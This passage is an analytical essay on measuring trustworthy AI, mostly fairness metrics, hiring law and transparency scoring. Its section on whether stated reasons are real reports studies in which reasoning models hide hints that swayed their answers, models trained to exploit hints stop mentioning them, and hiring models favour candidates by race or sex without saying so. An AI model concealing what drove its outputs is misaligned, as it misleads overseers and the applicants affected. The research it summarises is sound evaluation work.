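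Anyone who judges a risk acceptable is deciding, on other people's behalf, which harms are worth bearing. Suppose the ranking tool wrongly rejects 3 of every 100 qualified applicants, while the employer's recruiters used to reject 5. The maker may well judge the risk acceptable, and so may the employer, who also saves money. The three applicants bear the harm but had no part in the decision. They also can't tell from the figure whether the company is honest about its mistakes or would correct one if they complained, which is the kind of thing that makes an organisation trustworthy in O'Neill's sense.

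Laux and his co-authors also reviewed research on trust in public institutions that use AI. They found that trust comes in degrees and depends on more than the technology, including what people already think of the institution. They therefore doubt that the EU can produce trust by certifying that risks are acceptable. People may still distrust a sound system, or trust a bad one because it has been certified.

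One can reply that the law has to work with things an inspector can check. Regulators already treat lifts, toys and medicines this way. None of these is free of risk, but people can sensibly rely on them because regulators limit the danger and can punish makers who cheat. Besides setting a risk threshold, the Act requires records, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents, and it gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. Those duties directly concern how a company behaves when something goes wrong.

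The reply successfully defends the Act's method. Acceptable risk is a usable legal test, and it is hard to think of a better one that an authority could enforce. But the reply does less to justify the word "trustworthy". Lift inspectors certify that a lift meets safety rules without having to add that it deserves trust. Similarly, if a hiring tool passes under the Act, an authority can state that its maker tested it against thresholds fixed beforehand and judged the remaining risk acceptable. An applicant could learn more from that statement than from the word "trustworthy", especially if the maker had to publish the thresholds.

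## Testing for fairness

Metrics for fairness are better developed than those for any other principle. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 63 publications on the EU expert group's seven principles and found that surveys of the other six offered little that evaluators could score. But fairness metrics measure different things, and a tool that does well on one often has to do badly on another. Mathematics can't determine which kind of unequal result matters most for a given decision, so someone has to make that judgment.

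### Four measures, 200 applicants

Suppose that 200 people apply for a job through the hypothetical ranking tool, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Of these, 50 in group A and 20 in group B are suitable, meaning that they would do the job well. In each group, the tool shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
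| Suitable and shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 5 | 8 |
| Total shortlisted | 45 | 24 |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 89% | 67% |

In the formulas below, G is an applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant is suitable, and D = 1 means the tool shortlists them. P(D = 1 | G = a) is the probability that the tool shortlists an applicant, given that they belong to group A.

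*Demographic parity* requires the same shortlisting rate in both groups:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

The tool fails, because the rates are 45% and 24%. The impact ratio is 24/45, or 0.53.

*Equalised odds* requires that suitable applicants have the same chance of reaching the shortlist whichever group they belong to, and that unsuitable applicants do too:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

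The tool passes because, in both groups, it selects 80% of suitable applicants (the true positive rate, or TPR) and 10% of unsuitable ones (the false positive rate, or FPR). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which introduced the measure, points out that the measure lets group membership affect the result only through the quality the tool is meant to predict, here suitability.

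*Predictive parity* requires that a place on the shortlist mean the same thing for both groups:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

This probability is called the positive predictive value (PPV). The tool fails this test because 89% of shortlisted applicants from group A are suitable, compared with 67% of those from group B.

*Calibration within groups* applies to tools that give each person a score S between 0 and 1. Of the people who score 0.7, 70% should be suitable, in each group separately:

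P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s, for every score s

Some researchers use a weaker version without the final "= s". If 60% of the people in each group who scored 0.7 turned out to be suitable, the tool would pass the weaker version and fail the stricter one.

Calibration and predictive parity are similar, but a tool can have one without the other. Suppose a calibrated tool shortlists 40 people from each group, all of whom scored either 0.6 or 0.9. In group A, 10 scored 0.6 and 30 scored 0.9, so about 33 of the 40 are suitable. In group B, 30 scored 0.6 and 10 scored 0.9, so only about 27 are suitable. The tool lacks predictive parity because shortlisted people in group A are more likely to be suitable than those in group B, even though people with the same score are equally likely to be suitable in both groups.

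The measures also need different data. To check demographic parity, an auditor only needs to know who applied, which group they belong to and whom the tool shortlisted. Predictive parity requires knowing how the shortlisted people performed, which an employer can learn about those it hires. Equalised odds is the hardest to check because it depends on how suitable the rejected applicants were. In the example, the tool rejected 14 suitable people, 10 from group A and 4 from group B, but the employer will probably never learn that they were suitable. This may be one reason hiring audits, including those that New York City requires by law, usually report impact ratios.

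Records of who is suitable can also be wrong, because they often come from managers' ratings of past employees. If managers underrated people from group B, the true number of suitable applicants in that group might be 35, and a tool that reproduced the managers' prejudice could still pass a test of equalised odds.

### Why one tool cannot pass them all

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains the conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity with a single equation, which follows from counting the people on the shortlist.

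Take a group of N applicants, of whom a share p are suitable. The tool shortlists TPR × p × N suitable people and FPR × (1 − p) × N unsuitable people. PPV is the suitable share of the shortlist, so the number of unsuitable people on it, divided by the number of suitable people, equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

which rearranges to

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

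For group A, this gives 1 × 5/40 × 0.8 = 0.1. For group B, it gives 0.25 × 8/16 × 0.8 = 0.1. The two groups have the same false positive rate only because their PPVs differ.

If the company wants predictive parity as well, it could raise group B's PPV to 89%. The tool already shortlists 16 suitable people from group B, so it could shortlist at most two unsuitable ones. Two of the group's 80 unsuitable applicants is a false positive rate of 2.5%, compared with 10% in group A. An unsuitable applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to get an undeserved interview. The factor of four follows from the equation, since p/(1 − p) is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

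Better engineering does not remove the conflict unless the tool becomes good enough to shortlist no unsuitable people at all. It also disappears if the groups have the same share of suitable people. (A tool that never picked a suitable person would escape too, but nobody would buy it.)

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. When TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the gap between their shortlisting rates is the difference in p multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Here that is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points (45% against 24%). If the groups differ in p, the gap closes only when TPR equals FPR, which would mean the tool identifies suitable people no better than chance.

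Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, correctly replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. In the data, which covered 6,150 people scored in Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those rates, equal PPVs and equal TPRs would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because the tool also labelled a larger share of black reoffenders high-risk.

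In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores. The first of their three conditions is the stricter version of calibration within groups. The second is that suitable people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for unsuitable people. A scoring system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of suitable people.

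The example of the 200 applicants shows why. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in each group must add up to the number of suitable people in it. Let x be the average score of suitable people and y the average score of unsuitable people, with both averages the same across the two groups. For group A, 50x + 50y = 50, so y = 1 − x. For group B, 20x + 80y = 20, so y = (1 − x)/4. Both equations hold only when x = 1 and y = 0, so every suitable person must score 1 and everyone else 0.

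Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a panel of human recruiters.

### What the theorem leaves open

These results show that several measures, each proposed as a definition of fairness, cannot all hold at once in most real cases. They do not show that fairness is impossible, although people sometimes read them that way. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend any one of the measures, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one".

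The choice of fairness measure depends on how much harm a mistake does and who bears it. A suitable applicant will probably care most about having the same chance as other suitable people, which is one of the two conditions of equalised odds. A recruiter may care more about predictive parity. If shortlisted applicants from group B are less likely to be suitable, recruiters who notice will start to discount applicants from that group, including the good ones. Demographic parity is easiest to justify where the records of suitability are suspect, or where a law or policy aims at equal representation. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

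A tool can also score well on each measure and still produce a result that most people would call bad. A perfect tool would shortlist only the 50 suitable people in group A and the 20 in group B, but its impact ratio would be 0.4, worse than the flawed tool's 0.53. A lottery that gave every applicant a 30% chance would satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds but would be useless to the employer.

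The theorem also does not justify every gap that an auditor finds. If the tool shortlisted 80% of suitable applicants from group A but only 60% of those from group B, a company could not defend the gap just by pointing out that some unfairness is mathematically unavoidable. With the same applicants, the first version of the tool shortlisted 80% of suitable applicants from each group, so the company would need to explain why its own tool could not.

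For a hiring tool, equalised odds is probably closest to what most applicants mean by fair treatment. Employers can rarely measure it, so a sensible compromise is to calculate the impact ratio and investigate if the ratio is low. American regulators adopted roughly that approach in 1978.

### The four-fifths rule

The pass mark of 0.8 in many hiring audits comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted jointly. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The tool shortlists 45% of group A, so it would need to shortlist at least 36% of group B to pass, but it shortlists only 24%.

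The four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb with exceptions on both sides. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, smaller differences may still amount to adverse impact, for example where they are statistically and practically significant. Exceptions are necessary because the ratio does not account for sample size. If an employer picks 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but picking one more woman would raise it to 0.8. If it picks 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, although a gap of that size could hardly be due to chance.

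The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. Suppose an employer accepts 99% of applicants from one group and 96% from another. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.97, but applicants from the second group are four times as likely to be rejected.

Raghavan and Kim criticise the common belief that the rule defines discrimination in American law. They point out that courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive, and that it is a crude statistic that can flag harmless practices and miss harmful ones.

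The legal test under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has three steps, set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), and the ratio is relevant only to the first. A complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it falls more heavily on one group. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. An employer using the perfect tool, with its ratio of 0.4, would have a strong defence at the second step, while an employer using a lottery would not need one because its ratio would be about 1.

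The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, concluded in June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that liability for unequal results pressures employers to make decisions based on race, and that employers should only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It would presume that selection procedures are related to the job.

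The example of the 200 applicants shows that the worry about pressure is reasonable. To reach a ratio of 0.8 without changing group A's results, the tool must shortlist 36 people from group B, at least 16 of them unsuitable. A maker who adjusts the tool until the ratio passes could cause it to shortlist these unsuitable people. But the guidelines also let an employer keep a procedure with a low ratio if the employer validates it, for instance with data showing that scores predict performance at work.

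The presumption is the weaker part of the argument, at least for AI. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. She warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. When nobody can explain why a tool prefers one applicant, there is little basis for presuming that the reason is related to the job.

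The rule's official status is now in doubt. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency plans to rescind the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* adds that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has also taken down its 2023 AI guidance, which encouraged employers to check their tools for adverse impact, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

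Employers would be unwise, however, to stop comparing outcomes across groups. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ's opinion neither amends Title VII nor removes claims by private individuals or under state law. An audit that uses the 0.8 threshold can still be useful, but it should present the figure as a convention, not a federal safe harbour.

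### Why EU law has no equivalent number

EU discrimination law forbids apparently neutral rules that put people of a particular sex, ethnic origin or other protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rules have a legitimate aim and are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Its directives do not say how large the disadvantage must be. They also cover rules that *would* disadvantage a group, so a complainant may not need statistics.

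The *Seymour-Smith* case shows how courts assess statistical gaps between groups. Under a British rule, employees could complain of unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice said that this gap did not appear considerable, but that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the rule had affected women considerably more than men, but the Lords held that the government had justified it.

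An automated test with a threshold of 0.8 would have cleared the rule at the start and missed both questions the judges argued about. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed the European case law and concluded that its reliance on context and judicial judgement does not fit a fixed threshold. They propose that companies still report a statistic, a version of demographic parity that compares people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as qualifications, and that judges decide whether any remaining gap is unlawful.

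The AI Act fits this approach. According to McCormack and Bendechache, it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how accurate a system is for specific groups, which metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and why their performance metrics are appropriate. A maker of hiring tools will therefore have to choose a fairness measure and justify the choice.

### Language models, when there is nothing to count

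All four measures require a decision about a person that can turn out right or wrong. Language models often make no such decision. They may draft a job advert, summarise an interview or answer a maths question, which leaves an evaluator with no shortlisting rates to compare. Researchers have therefore developed other tests.

The best-known question-answering test is the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ (Parrish et al., 2022), which supplied nearly all the questions on bias in the Bench-2-CoP count. Each item describes two people from different social groups and asks a question that invites a stereotyped answer. An item might read: "A man and a woman both applied for the engineering job. Who struggled with the maths test?" The model can choose the man, the woman or "can't be determined". The last is correct because the text doesn't say who struggled. Another version adds a sentence that does,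 and the model should then follow the text whether or not it fits the stereotype.

The score is 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers that pick a person) − 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the model's picks fit the stereotype as often as they go against it. For items without enough information to answer, the benchmark multiplies the result by the error rate, so a model that seldom guesses scores near 0. Suppose a model answers 1,000 such items and correctly says "can't be determined" 900 times. Of its 100 guesses, 70 fit the stereotype. The formula gives 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and multiplying by the error rate of 0.1 gives a final score of 0.04.

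That low score is less reassuring than it looks, because the model got it mostly by declining to answer. When it did pick someone, it chose the stereotyped person 70% of the time. The ranking tool cannot decline, because it has to return a full ranking when a recruiter asks it to order 200 applicants.

A matched-name test comes closer to how employers use such a tool. Economists devised the method to study human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each a name that Americans tend to associate with either white or black people. CVs with white-sounding names drew a response 9.65% of the time, and those with black-sounding names 6.45%, a ratio of 0.67. The test is simpler with a language model because an evaluator can submit the same CV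 to the same model under each name and compare the scores.

When two CVs differ only in the name, a consistent difference in their results must be due to the name. Comparing them is therefore good evidence of one kind of unequal treatment, though names can also suggest age or social class. The test will not detect unequal results that have other causes. For example, a tool that marks down career breaks would treat matching CVs from Emily and Greg identically, but it would still shortlist fewer women because women take more career breaks.

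In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave higher scores to women than to men with similar experience, education and skills, and lower scores to black men. At a given cut-off, the differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. If an employer normally hires 20% of applicants, a loss of 3 points lowers the rate to 17%, a ratio of 0.85. An audit with a pass mark of 0.8 would pass this employer, although across a million applications many people would miss out on a job because of the difference.

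The direction of bias varies between studies. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on hiring decisions. In simple tests, an instruction to avoid bias had seemed to solve the problem. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring black over white candidates and women over men. The models also reacted to indirect clues, such as the college an applicant had attended, and their written reasoning did not reveal this bias.

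The results of these two studies partly conflict on who is disadvantaged, at least for black men. The studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so the conflict doesn't mean that either is wrong. For an evaluator, it is more useful to know that the same model can look unbiased in a bare test and biased after someone adds a paragraph about the company. All these models have since been superseded, and the figures may not hold for current ones. But there is no obvious reason why context would not affect newer models too, and an employer who wants to know whether its own tool is biased needs to test it with its own prompts.

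*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether benchmark scores predict behaviour in longer, more realistic tasks. It took three standard measures of the link between gender and occupation, all based on very short answers, such as whether a model continues a sentence about an occupation with "he" or "she". It compared these with matching measures for longer texts that people might request: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for learners of English. Scores on the short tests had no significant correlation with scores on the long ones, and the least biased model on the short tests was also the least biased on the long ones no more often than would be expected by chance.

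That is a serious problem for anyone who quotes a benchmark score as evidence of fairness. The study covers only gender and occupation, though, and it did not compare BBQ scores with hiring decisions, where the harm is a lost interview rather than a sexist bedtime story. Until someone shows that a benchmark predicts unequal treatment in a particular use, it is safest to read a good score as showing that the model did well on that benchmark. A poor score deserves more attention because it shows, at least, that the model can produce stereotypes without being asked to in a simple test.

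### Questions that no fairness metric answers

McCormack and Bendechache observe that researchers use "diversity", "non-discrimination" and "fairness" interchangeably. Treating the terms as synonyms makes papers easier to classify, but it obscures how much of the EU group's requirement has no metric. The requirement also covers accessibility, design that works for everyone, and participation by the people the system affects.

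Consultation is the clearest gap. The impact ratio would be the same whether a company asked disabled applicants, trade unions and rejected candidates what worries them about the ranking tool or asked nobody. A process check can establish that meetings took place, but only someone who attended them can say whether the company changed anything as a result.

Access is hard to measure too, because an impact ratio leaves out people who cannot apply, like the rural candidates without a fast connection. An auditor could count abandoned forms, but few companies know which of the people who gave up had a disability. The count would also miss people who never opened the form because they had heard it did not work with a screen reader.

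The metrics also don't show whether an employer should use the tool at all, because they only compare groups with each other. A tool that judged character from the shape of an applicant's face could treat every group equally badly and still satisfy demographic parity, as the lottery did. A tool that accurately predicted who would stay in a job might do so by inferring who was likely to become pregnant or fall ill. An employer might reasonably refuse to use either tool, and a higher accuracy score would strengthen the case against the second.

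## Assessing transparency and explainability

An employer can use a fair ranking tool and still tell applicants nothing about it. The OECD asks AI actors to tell people four things: what AI systems can and cannot do, when they are dealing with one, why it produced an output, and what they need to know to challenge that output. A company can do well on one and badly on the rest. For example, the maker of the hypothetical ranking tool might publish detailed accuracy results while a rejected applicant is never told that software ranked her CV.

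All four kinds of information should be "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art. Only the duty to give reasons is further qualified, by "where feasible and useful". A company that cannot explain how its model reached a result is therefore still expected to give the applicant information they can use to contest it. Companies can often do this. For example, an applicant who learns that the tool recorded two years of experience instead of twelve can object without knowing anything about the model.

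| What people should learn | Who needs it most | A check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can and cannot do | Recruiters and other buyers | Read what the developer and the maker have published |
| That they are dealing with AI | Applicants | Apply for a job and note what appears on the screen |
| Why the system gave this output | Applicants and recruiters | Change one fact at a time and run the tool again |
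| How to challenge the output | Rejected applicants | Make a complaint and follow it to the end |

### Scoring developers on what they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford University, scores companies that develop general-purpose models on how much they tell the public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 yes/no indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as training data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including whether the developer published its risk evaluations, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as how the company enforces its usage policy.

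Seven of the 13 companies in that edition wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers separately scored every indicator, agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a week to respond, and their corrections and new disclosures raised scores by nearly 10 points on average. IBM scored highest with 95, and Midjourney and xAI scored lowest with 14 each.

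| Edition | Companies | Average score | Indicators | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original 100 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 | Companies' own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged | Seven company reports; six compiled by the researchers |

No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

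The rise in 2024 was due in large part to the new procedure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used reports that 14 developers had prepared for it, in which each company disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The public benefited from these disclosures, but they came from asking companies directly and don't show that the companies' habits changed.

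Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has since declined. The fall from 58 to 41 is weak evidence by itself, because they also made the criteria stricter. A vague description of a model's capabilities used to earn a point, but a developer now has to list the capabilities it specifically targeted in the later stages of training. The mix of companies also changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the nine companies in both editions averaged about 49 in 2025, only 5 or 6 points less than the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the rest, partly because outsiders cannot find information that a company has never published.

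Individual answers are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 OpenAI named the provider of its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but in 2025 neither company disclosed that information. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, states that 30% of the developers the team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%.

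For someone choosing a model for a hiring tool, the details matter more than the total. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published risk evaluations at release. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a buyer cannot tell whether a high benchmark score reflects ability or memorized answers.

A company can also be fully open about a bad practice. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives the example of a developer that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour. It would get the point for wages, while a developer that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not. This is a sensible way to score disclosure, because a journalist or a trade union can use the one-cent figure. But IBM's 95 is therefore a score for openness, and the paper warns against reading such scores as a measure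 of responsibility. It also warns that companies could use good scores to fend off scrutiny or regulation that would force them to change what they do.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks for the Act by Guldimann and colleagues, tests for this with 74 scenarios. Each includes a yes/no question, sometimes plain and sometimes deliberately misleading, and the correct answer is always no, meaning that the model is not human. The score is the share of correct answers, so a model that claims to be human in three scenarios gets 71/74, or 0.96.

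The right answer is always no, so a model that answered no to every question would get full marks. Adding a few questions whose right answer is yes, such as "Are you a computer program?", would identify such a model.

A larger problem is that the test covers the model without the product around it. An applicant who uploads a CV to the ranking tool never converses with the model, so she cannot ask what it is. Another company might sell a chatbot that interviews candidates and instruct the model to play a recruiter called Anna, and the model may then answer differently than it did in the benchmark. Conversely, a model that sometimes claims to be human could run inside a product with a clear notice at the top of every screen that users are dealing with an AI, and they would be properly informed.

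An evaluator would learn more by applying for a job through the employer's website, recording when a notice appears and how easy it is to see, and then asking real applicants what they understood. Suppose the notice is on page nine of the privacy policy and only 30 of 200 applicants know afterwards that software ranked them. The employer has disclosed its use of AI, but 170 applicants are still unaware of it.

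### Calibration in place of interpretability

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to "interpret the system's output". Guldimann and colleagues wanted to test this, but judged in 2024 that most methods of tracing how a large language model arrives at an answer did not scale to realistic uses. They measured calibration instead, which is how closely a model's confidence matches the rate at which it is right. In one test, the model assessed its own answers to trivia questions. In another, they used the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options as its confidence.

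The metric is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts n answers into M groups by confidence. For each group Bₘ, the evaluator takes the gap between the share of correct answers, acc(Bₘ), and the average confidence, conf(Bₘ), then weights that gap by the group's share of all the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 80% of those right. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 55% of those right. Then

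ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08

The model's confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average. In this example it is overconfident in both groups, but an equally underconfident model would get the same figure.

A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence scores are not very useful. If it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Averaging within a group can also hide problems. Suppose the 60 answers at 90% confidence concern 30 typed CVs, which the model reads correctly every time, and 30 scanned CVs, of which it reads 24 correctly. It is right in 54 of the 60 cases, or 90%, so the group adds nothing to the calibration error, even though the model is right on only 80% of the scans.

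Even perfect calibration does not explain how a tool reaches its scores. Suppose two tools for ranking applicants give each person the same score, but one uses experience and the other uses postcode, which happens to correlate with experience among these applicants. Their calibration errors are identical, yet a rejected applicant who could see the reasons would have a strong objection to the use of postcodes and perhaps none to the use of experience.

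Guldimann and colleagues concede that their measure misses aspects of interpretability, but defend it as a way to judge how far people can trust a model's own assessments. That defence is fair for recruiters, who can double-check only the doubtful rankings if the tool's confidence is reliable. The measure is much less useful to applicants, who want to know what counted against them. COMPL-AI nevertheless reports the result under "interpretability", and a reader who sees only that heading will probably expect more than the measure provides.

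### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The reasons language models give for their answers are at least in plain words, as the OECD asks. Many models, known as reasoning models, also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call these reasons or chains of reasoning *faithful* if they mention what actually influenced the answer.

To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers plant an influence and look for it in the text. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a suggestion from the user and an answer in the question's metadata. They influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and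 Young checked how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint.

The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged users' suggestions only 53.9% of the time. A recruiter could easily make such a suggestion without meaning to. For example, she might mention that she enjoyed meeting a candidate, and the tool might then move him up the list but give his project experience as the reason.

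These percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used keyword patterns and then a panel of three language models. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For users' suggestions, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, barely better than chance. Anthropic's researchers used the same six categories of hint in 2025 and reported a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but some of the difference from Young's figure could come from the classification method. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than quoting any single rate as a fact about a model.

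The rate also leaves out how easily hints influence a model. If hints influence 10 of model A's 100 answers and it discloses this in 4 of them, its rate is 40%. If they influence 50 of model B's 100 answers and it discloses this in 40, its rate is 80%. Model B appears twice as faithful, yet it has 10 answers with an undisclosed influence and model A has 6. An evaluator should therefore report how often hints influence a model as well as how often the model discloses it.

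Encouragingly, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that swayed them significantly more often than other models do. But people who use a finished product may see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found words related to the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. Keyword searches are crude, and a longer text has more room for a keyword, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, a recruiter who reads only the answer will usually find no trace of the hint. One indicator in the Transparency Index gives developers a point for letting users see the reasoning. That seems worth rewarding, as long as nobody takes the reasoning for a complete account of what influenced the answer.

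Training can make a model's stated reasoning less reliable. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers rewarded models during training for exploiting hints, the models mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. A developer who rewards only correct final answers may therefore get a model that takes shortcuts and leaves them out of its reasoning.

All these experiments used exam questions, where an evaluator can plant a hint and know that it was there. Real job applications are less controlled, and a model that admits to one influence may omit several others. The closest evidence from hiring is the 2025 study of realistic hiring prompts, in which models favoured candidates by race and sex without revealing this in their written reasoning. The study tested older models, but applicants would most want to know about this kind of influence on a decision.

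Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning text may be highly informative for monitoring even if it is not fully faithful, because it correlates with the behaviour that matters for safety. This is persuasive for a developer who scans thousands of transcripts for signs of cheating and can tolerate missing some, but less so for an applicant trying to understand one decision, because a reason that is usually right may be wrong in her case.

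### Testing reasons by changing the facts

An evaluator can test a model's stated reasons by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the ranking tool puts an applicant in 140th place and gives "limited management experience" as the reason. The evaluator adds five years of management to the CV and reruns the tool. If the applicant stays near 140th, the stated reason was wrong or at least very incomplete. If deleting a two-year career break lifts her to 60th, the break affected her rank, even if the tool's explanation left it out.

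An evaluator can test any product that accepts a second application by resubmitting an application with facts changed and checking whether the outcome changes. The result is easy to explain to the person concerned, but the test takes many runs, and changing one fact at a time misses facts that matter only in combination. The evaluator also has to think of a fact, such as a career break, before testing whether it matters.

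Tools that examine a model's internal activity might help with that last difficulty. Young points to research into whether models hold internal information about an answer's correctness that their written reasoning omits. If they do, such tools could flag an unfaithful explanation that seems sound. An engineer could also check whether the ranking model's internal activity encodes an applicant's sex when the CV doesn't state it. A positive result would be a good reason to investigate further but would not prove discrimination, because a model can encode a fact without using it. The engineer would still have to alter the CV or the internal activity and see whether the ranking changed.

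A company can avoid much of this trouble by using a simpler model. Guldimann and colleagues accept that people can interpret some restricted kinds, such as linear formulas and small decision trees. If a tool gives 4 points for each year of relevant experience and 10 for a professional certificate, an applicant with five years and no certificate can work out that she scored 20 and would have scored 30 with the certificate. A formula like this may pick worse candidates than a language model would, and it can't read a covering letter. But a maker that says its model is too complex to explain chose that model, so an evaluator can reasonably ask whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of explainability.

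### Challenging the result

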